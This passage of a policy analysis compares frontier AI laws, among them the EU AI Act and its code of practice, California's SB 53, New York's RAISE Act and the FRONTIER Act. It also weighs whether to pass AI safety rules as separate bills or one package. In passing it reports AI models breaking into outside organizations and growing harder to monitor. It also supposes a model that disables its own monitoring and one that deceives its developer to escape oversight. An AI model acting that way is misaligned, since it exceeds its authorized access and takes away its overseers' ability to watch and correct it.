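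According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission's rule is that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Alder's invented model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so Birch would have to use more than 5 × 10^25, at a cost of $50 million. Birch's $40 million version, which SB 1047 would have treated as a new covered model, would fall below that threshold. The European rule exempts more of the companies that adapt models from a developer's duties than SB 1047 would have, but it leaves more modified versions without a developer who has to assess them.

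### A code in three chapters

The Act says little about how to evaluate a model or how much mitigation is enough. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, were written separately, and companies can sign them individually. The first two help any developer comply with Article 53, while the third concerns only models with systemic risk (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

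The transparency chapter is mostly a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes what a copyright policy should contain. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is much more demanding. Its signatories agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and submit a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also accept that appropriate safeguards will often have to be at least state of the art. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

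The safety chapter also contains the closest European equivalent to the audits that American legislators kept removing. CSIS notes that the AI Act does not require third-party evaluations, but the code asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of auditors that worried legislators in California, but a company could abuse it by not searching very hard.

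The Commission's main list of signatories has 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller ones have no model with systemic risk, and the safety chapter is optional for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far.

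Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about scope, since several of the code's measures, including outside evaluators, are not mentioned in the Act. But a voluntary code can reasonably go beyond the legal minimum, and Meta remained free to comply in another way. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

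xAI's decision is good evidence that separating duties can win support for some of them. With a single document, xAI would have had to accept copyright terms it disliked or reject the safety terms too, and it might well have rejected both. The gain is worth having, given Bullock's criticism of xAI's safety framework in California.

Still, the Commission's page lists only one company as having chosen a single chapter. Meta could have done the same but didn't, so separating the chapters does not help much with a company that objects to the whole approach.

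The comparison with splitting a bill is also limited. By declining two chapters, xAI gave up an easier way to prove compliance, but it still has to obey the Act's rules on documentation and copyright and show the Commission that it does so by "alternative adequate means". If a legislature splits a bill and one part fails, the duties in that part never become law. The EU's separate directive on AI liability shows this risk. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

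### Whistleblower protection from an older directive

The AI Act covers whistleblowers in one sentence, Article 87, which applies the EU's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of violations of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). It can be this short because the directive already defined whom it protects, how they may report and what counts as retaliation. Congress has no comparable general law to extend, so Senator Grassley's bill has to create these rules for AI workers.

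The directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers employees in any job, former employees, job applicants, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. Workers can report to a regulator without telling their employer first. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

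The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, but not reports of every serious danger. This is its main gap, and the one that Grassley's bill is meant to fill. The gap matters less in Europe than it would in the United States because the AI Act's duties are so broad. The directive could protect the engineer at Elm who discovered that a model could turn off its own monitoring, if she worked in Dublin and Elm already sold the model in Europe. If Elm did little about the danger, it may have broken its duty to mitigate systemic risks, and she would need only reasonable grounds to believe this.

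Her protection would be much less certain in California, where many frontier developers have their headquarters. A directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and a court in Dublin or Paris may have no power over an American company that dismisses an American employee. A purpose-built law could address this and cover shares and work visas, which the directive does not mention. The code's safety chapter refers to reports about systemic risks, whether or not they involve a violation, but it lists the absence of retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, so a dismissed worker would have little to enforce.

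The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 87's whistleblower protection starts on the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For a year, staff could not count on protection if they reported a developer for breaking those duties. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the Commission opened a confidential reporting tool during that year but warned that the directive's protection against retaliation would not automatically apply. Some staff were protected anyway, because the directive already covered areas such as product safety, privacy and information security (Law Society Gazette, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). A legislature that relies on an older law can avoid this gap by starting the protection on the same day as the new duties.

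### What the simplification package changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The rules for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

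One slow part of a comprehensive law therefore need not delay the rest. The Act gave its chapters different starting dates, so legislators could postpone one without changing the others. Congress could also set different dates within a single frontier bill, for example by requiring incident reports immediately and audits once there are enough auditors.

Two smaller changes affect frontier developers:

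- **The code.** The Commission lost its power to turn a code of practice into general rules through an implementing act. The amending law says that these codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory is complying. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.
- **The AI Office.** It already supervised AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It now supervises them when two companies in the same corporate group made the system and the model, with some exceptions. It also covers AI built into very large online platforms.

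An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the package as giving the AI Office new powers to fine developers of general-purpose models. This seems to be a mistake, because the amending law's explanation ties the new powers to AI systems, and the original Act already included the power to fine model developers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fir, the invented developer with average revenue of $10 billion a year, could be fined about $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. National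 regulators share enforcement of other parts of the Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so Europe avoids the overlapping enforcement that American companies complain about.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than thirty developers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two parallel sets of questions under the same act, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency.

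The first serious test came from the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office questioned both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, the Commission asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

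Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that developers put on the European market, while one of the OpenAI models was an unreleased prototype. The voluntary code may be more useful to the Commission here than the Act, because its safety chapter calls for evaluation throughout a model's life and both companies signed it.

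By early December, the Commission had apparently not fined a developer or restricted a general-purpose model. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that an official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers before enforcement began. Three months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a complicated incident, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

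Staffing is more worrying. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups later wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power developers use and how their models perform in safety tests.

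## Arguments for and against splitting, tested on the bills

Legislators have kept some parts of frontier AI bills almost every time and repeatedly removed others. In the table, "kept", "dropped" and "added" compare each text with its predecessor: SB 53 with SB 1047, New York's law with its own first draft, Illinois's law with SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act with the Great American AI Act draft.

| Part | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | European Union |
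|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept | Yes | Kept | In a voluntary code |
| Incident reports | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept | Yes | Kept | Yes |
| Compliance audit | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Added | Yes | Kept | None |
| Adequacy assessment | Yes, in effect | Dropped | None | None | Yes | Kept for the largest developers | In a voluntary code |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Kept, but narrower | Dropped | Kept | Yes, for reports of violations | Left to a separate bill | In an older directive |
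| Liability for harm | Yes, in suits by the state | Dropped | None | None | None | None | Separate proposal, withdrawn |
| Power or duty to stop or withhold a model | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | None | None | Added | Yes |
| Preemption of state law | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Broad, for three years | Three subjects, no end date | Not applicable |

The table leaves out Senator Grassley's bill, which deals only with whistleblowers, and the 2026 audit laws in California and Virginia, which require nothing of developers.

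Safety frameworks and incident reports appear in every American text. The leading companies published frameworks before any law required them to, so they had little reason to oppose that duty. Liability for harm has the worst record, with no American text in the table including it since SB 1047. Audit requirements disappeared in California and New York but returned in Illinois and Congress. The power to stop a model disappeared from the state laws and returned only in the FRONTIER Act, after the government's improvised action against Fable 5.

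Whistleblower protection has done worse than its popularity would suggest. New York's legislators dropped it, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act left it out. It depends less on the rest of a bill than any other duty does, so it can easily go in a separate bill, but that also makes it easy to omit.

These cases cannot show the effect of splitting alone. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, Senator Wiener removed several duties, an expert group published its advice, and the largest companies stopped opposing him openly. Any of these changes might explain why Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The cases are more useful for checking whether each argument describes something that happened.

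### The case for separate bills

A governor must usually accept or reject a bill whole, so one disputed duty can block several that hardly anyone opposes. Few critics of SB 1047 objected to published safety protocols, and two of its opponents in Congress said they would support its whistleblower provisions, but neither measure became law in California in 2024.

About two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo showed how much agreement remained. Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and was running the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They had disagreed about SB 1047 and still did. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they jointly proposed four measures:

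- **New capabilities.** A company would tell the public when it first observed that a model had reached a major new capability, as measured by the company's own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it got there, and the federal AI Safety Institute could announce the news without naming the company.
- **Training goals.** A company would publish the principles it trains its models to follow. Users could then tell whether strange behavior was intended.
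- **Safety cases.** A company would publish its reasons for believing that a model will pursue the intended goals, or at least that it will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Legislators would start from the final text of SB 1047, which Ball and Kokotajlo thought was close to ideal.

Ball and Kokotajlo argued that each measure would help on its own, whether as a law or a voluntary commitment, and that together they would form a robust system. They put transparency first because the most advanced research happens inside a few companies that rarely publish it, so the public might pass harmful laws out of ignorance or do nothing when action was needed.

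SB 53 enacted part of this program a year later. It protects whistleblowers, though fewer than SB 1047 would have, and it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which resemble a short safety case. The July 2025 draft also required a developer to tell the state when a model first reached the developer's own danger threshold, but legislators removed that duty. SB 53 does not require companies to publish their training goals. Agreement between two people from opposite sides was therefore a fair guide to which subjects could pass, but not to which specific provisions would.

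The four measures are also less independent than Ball and Kokotajlo suggested. The first relies on a safety plan, which no law required in 2024. A company without a plan would have had no threshold to report, and a company with a vague plan could have decided that no threshold had been reached.

#### Agreed parts in Congress

The evidence from Congress is less encouraging. In June 2026, the House science committee approved ten narrow AI bills, most of them unanimously. Members reached this agreement partly by keeping disputes out. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to amend a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use so that the government could also study the effects on nearby communities. She did not offer the amendment and, according to Roll Call, said the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she did. The chair replied that he encouraged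 debate but that nobody should assume the committee would automatically consider an amendment.

Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, made the same complaint. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, she welcomed the bills but said Republicans had voted down or barred several Democratic priorities, including young people's exposure to AI and the role of community colleges. Narrow bills can move quickly because they leave out disputed subjects, which may then have no bill at all.

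Even these bills stalled after committee. Saxena reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Senator Grassley's short whistleblower bill, introduced in May 2025, had apparently not received a committee vote by July 2026. By contrast, the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for a single bill covering frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Breadth is evidently not the main factor in whether a bill passes.

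#### The right committee for each part

Separate bills can go to the legislators who know each subject. The House version of Grassley's bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, which handles employment law. The FRONTIER Act went to two other committees, according to LegiScan. Adding the whistleblower text to the FRONTIER Act would probably have brought in a third committee. That may be why the sponsors left it out, though they have not said so.

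Specialists can review part of a bill without making it a separate bill, as two California committees did with SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) states that the whistleblower section fell under the Assembly Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction and that the Judiciary Committee had already analyzed it thoroughly. The argument for splitting is therefore stronger in Congress, where sending a bill to another committee is more likely to stall it.

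#### Learning before adding burdens

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that if legislators require transparency first, published safety frameworks and model documentation could give them the evidence to judge whether further regulation is warranted. Companies would then avoid paying for rules that turn out to be useless, and legislators would avoid writing bad safety practices into law.

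The main objection is that the evidence may come too late. The California committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, on this "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities suddenly leap ahead.

Legislators have already learned from SB 53. Within about five months of the law taking effect, Bullock could point to xAI's thin safety framework as evidence that a disclosure law needs a minimum standard of quality. Without a duty to publish, critics would have had no xAI framework to compare with those of its competitors.

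But legislators acted before SB 53 had produced most of the evidence it will provide, such as the yearly summaries of incident reports that begin in 2027. Illinois passed its audit requirement in May 2026, and the federal sponsors released their draft the following month. Legislators seem to have responded more to new models and security incidents than to any planned review.

Legislators also weakened this argument when they narrowed SB 53. The law no longer requires a developer to report stolen model weights or a loss of control unless someone is killed or injured. The state may therefore never learn of near misses, which are some of the best evidence about whether stricter rules are needed.

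#### Limiting the damage from a court defeat

If a court strikes down one law, a separate law remains in force. This matters because transparency duties can be challenged as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making large social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. It left a lower court to decide whether the rest of the law could remain in force.

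If a court rejected the duty to publish a safety framework, a separate whistleblower law would keep working, but a separate law on compliance audits would achieve little. Splitting protects the parts that work alone, and a severability clause in a single bill would protect most of those too.

### The case for keeping the parts together

#### Parts that need one another

The most serious argument against splitting a bill is that one part may be worth much less without the others. Bullock writes that audits are supposed to stop transparency duties from "becoming meaningless box-checking exercises". Audits can also depend on transparency duties. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines the compliance audit by reference to the developer's published framework, so Congress could not pass the audit section alone without rewriting it.

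Transparency duties also strengthen whistleblower protection, because they turn a company's broken safety commitments into violations that employees can report.

Splitting a bill can leave gaps between the resulting laws. Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protection, and the California committee pointed out that this left outside auditors and red-teamers (people who test a model by attacking it) unprotected. This seemed to matter less at the time because legislators had also removed the audits. A year later, California passed SB 813 to designate auditors. If one of these auditors warns the Attorney General about a dangerous model, SB 53 does not stop the developer from ending the auditor's contract in retaliation. A legislator working on both parts at once would have been more likely to notice this gap.

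This argument is weaker when a legislature adds the parts in a sensible order, as California could by adding Illinois's audit rule to SB 53. The danger is that a legislature passes the dependent part before the part it relies on, or forgets to connect the two.

#### Definitions that diverge

Separate bills may define the same term differently, which can be confusing. California's SB 53 and the draft federal Great American AI Act illustrate the problem, although both cover many subjects. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers. California's definition includes some deception but covers stolen model weights only if someone is hurt.

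A company subject to both texts could face two opposite results:

| Event, with nobody hurt | California's SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model weights | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable | Not reportable on that ground |

The company could not simply follow the stricter law, because neither law is stricter on both points. The FRONTIER Act fixed this by covering both events.

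These differences arose between two legislatures, not between two halves of a split bill. A single bill can also be inconsistent. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" for the computing threshold, but the definitions are in numbered paragraphs and there is no subsection (l). Drafters of separate bills can avoid most problems of this kind by having the later bill adopt the earlier one's definitions.

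#### Less pressure for the hard part

Once legislators have passed a popular transparency law, they can tell voters that they have dealt with AI safety. Supporters of audits or liability then have to persuade them to return to the subject for a bill that lacks the popular provisions. Companies may support the transparency law because it makes audit and liability requirements harder to pass later.

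California fits this pattern. More than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, the state still does not require audits, and SB 813 expressly makes them optional. But California's legislators had also removed audits from other AI bills, so they might have refused them anyway. Illinois fits the opposite pattern. Its legislators borrowed the Californian text and added audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. California's law may have made audits easier to pass in Illinois, because companies had already accepted most of the wording.

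Bullock gives another reason to accept an imperfect first law. He doubts that the Commerce Department would enforce the Great American AI Act draft with much enthusiasm at first, but argues that having the legal powers in place would still be useful when political pressure grows. This reason applies only if the first law allows an agency to do more, which New York's law does and California's mostly does not.

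Preemption makes passing the easy part first much riskier, because Congress could bar the states from supplying the parts it left out.

#### Something to trade

Some provisions can pass only if they are combined with something the other side wants. Bullock calls the Great American AI Act draft a true compromise that "everyone hates". Republicans who wanted fewer state laws accepted federal duties, and Democrats who wanted federal duties accepted limits on the states. Each half would probably have failed as a separate bill. The Senate had already rejected, 99–1, a preemption proposal that offered almost nothing in return.

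The sponsors seem to have understood this when they divided the draft. They left AI education and research computing to other bills because the bargain did not depend on those subjects. The FRONTIER Act still combines federal duties with preemption, but it narrows both.

This is the best-supported argument against splitting, but it applies only when different groups want different parts of a bill. It gives little reason to combine a framework with whistleblower protection, since mostly the same people support both.

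A narrow bill also tends to grow again. Defense One reported that a month after the FRONTIER Act appeared, one of its cosponsors was trying to add rules on containment. Members add provisions to a bill that might pass, even if its sponsors wanted to keep it narrow.

#### The cost of following several laws

A company subject to several laws may have to file different forms, meet different deadlines and get legal advice for each. From January 2027, a large developer operating in California, New York and Illinois will have to report incidents to three state agencies and file ownership statements in two states. A year later, one of the three states will also require an audit.

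That burden comes from having three legislatures. Within one state, splitting a bill adds little work if the resulting laws share definitions and an agency. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the burden on companies, but it would do so by replacing state laws with federal ones.

The California committee quoted a related objection to SB 53's whistleblower section from CalChamber and two technology trade groups, who argued that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion and that existing law already protected employees. Existing law does protect employees who report violations, but many dangers in AI development don't involve breaking a law. The groups also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health, although its whistleblower section covers fraud and securities violations. The risk of confusion is real, but a general law covering serious dangers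 in every industry would be a better answer than leaving employees who report such dangers unprotected.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature could pass transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and audit requirements as three bills or one package. The invented values below show how much each measure would improve safety, with all three together worth 100.

| Bill | Chance of passing | Value |
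|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 60% | 40 |
| Whistleblower protection | 50% | 20 |
| Audits | 20% | 40 |
| One package with all three | 30% | 100 |

Audits make the package less likely to pass than a transparency bill alone, but its popular parts make it more likely to pass than an audit bill alone. We assume for now that each separate bill's chance of passing does not depend on the others.

If each part is as useful alone as it is alongside the others, the expected value of the three bills is 0.6 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 42. The package's expected value is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so splitting is better. The package would need more than a 42 percent chance of passing to beat splitting. Splitting is also safer, with an 84 percent chance that at least one bill passes, though the chance that all three pass is only 6 percent.

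If audits are worth only 5 points without transparency, splitting is still better. Audits pass without transparency only 8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.4), and the loss is 35 points each time, so the expected value of splitting falls by 2.8, to 39.2.

The result changes if transparency also needs audits to work well. Suppose that without audits companies publish vague documents, so transparency is worth 15 instead of 40. Transparency passes without audits 48 percent of the time, so the expected value of splitting falls by another 12, to 27.2, which is slightly worse than the package.

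The calculations so far assume that passing one bill does not change the others' chances. But a transparency law might make an audit law easier to pass, by giving auditors something to check, or harder, by reducing the pressure for further legislation. The last two rows of this table keep the assumption that transparency and audits need each other, and change only the chance that an audit law passes after a transparency law does.

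| Assumption | Three bills | Package | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts are independent | 42 | 30 | Three bills |
| Audits need transparency | 39.2 | 30 | Three bills |
| Audits and transparency need each other | 27.2 | 30 | Package |
| As above, but a transparency law raises the chance of audits from 20% to 50% | 38.9 | 30 | Three bills |
| As above, but a transparency law lowers the chance of audits from 20% to 10% | 23.3 | 30 | Package |

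With these numbers, splitting is better whenever the chance of audits after a transparency law is above about 27 percent. The factual disagreements that matter most are therefore how much transparency achieves alone and whether passing it helps or hurts the next bill. Ball and Kokotajlo's view that each measure is useful alone supports the first row, and Bullock's worry about box-checking supports the third. Illinois is some evidence for the fourth row and California for the fifth, but one state is very little evidence for either.

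The example also allows only one attempt. California's legislators passed a comprehensive bill, saw it vetoed, and had a narrower law exactly a year later. Being able to try again makes an ambitious first bill less risky, provided that nothing terrible happens during the delay.

### Research on omnibus bills and single-subject rules

The chances of passage in the example are guesses, and research on other kinds of legislation offers only rough guidance. In *Getting Around Gridlock* (2000), Glen Krutz found that the use of omnibus bills, which combine many subjects, was associated with Congress passing more important legislation. This supports the idea that packages can help pass proposals that would otherwise fail. But a study of this kind has few Congresses to compare, and leaders may build packages mainly when they already expect to have the votes.

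In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson compared the texts of bills and laws from about two decades to find "hitchhikers", proposals that Congress enacted as part of another bill. Counting hitchhikers makes Congress look more productive and less partisan than the usual count of successful bills does. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than became law on their own.

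That finding makes the choice between splitting and packaging less stark, because a sponsor can introduce a separate bill and later attach it to a larger one. This already happens with frontier AI proposals. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft incorporated several existing bipartisan bills, including one to give the government's AI testing center a permanent legal basis. Grassley and Coons tried to attach their whistleblower bill to the annual defense bill. However, the study does not show that attaching a bill helps it pass, since leaders may choose proposals that were already popular.

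Single-subject rules would force legislators to split some packages, but courts may not apply them predictably. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen tested this in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), using the votes of appellate judges in five states. In states that enforced the rule strictly, judges upheld a measure about twice as often when their party affiliation suggested they agreed with its policy. The difference was small where enforcement was lenient. The study covered ballot initiatives, which voters pass directly, so the results may not carry over to bills. But they suggest a stricter rule for AI legislation could give judges who dislike a safety law another reason to strike it down.
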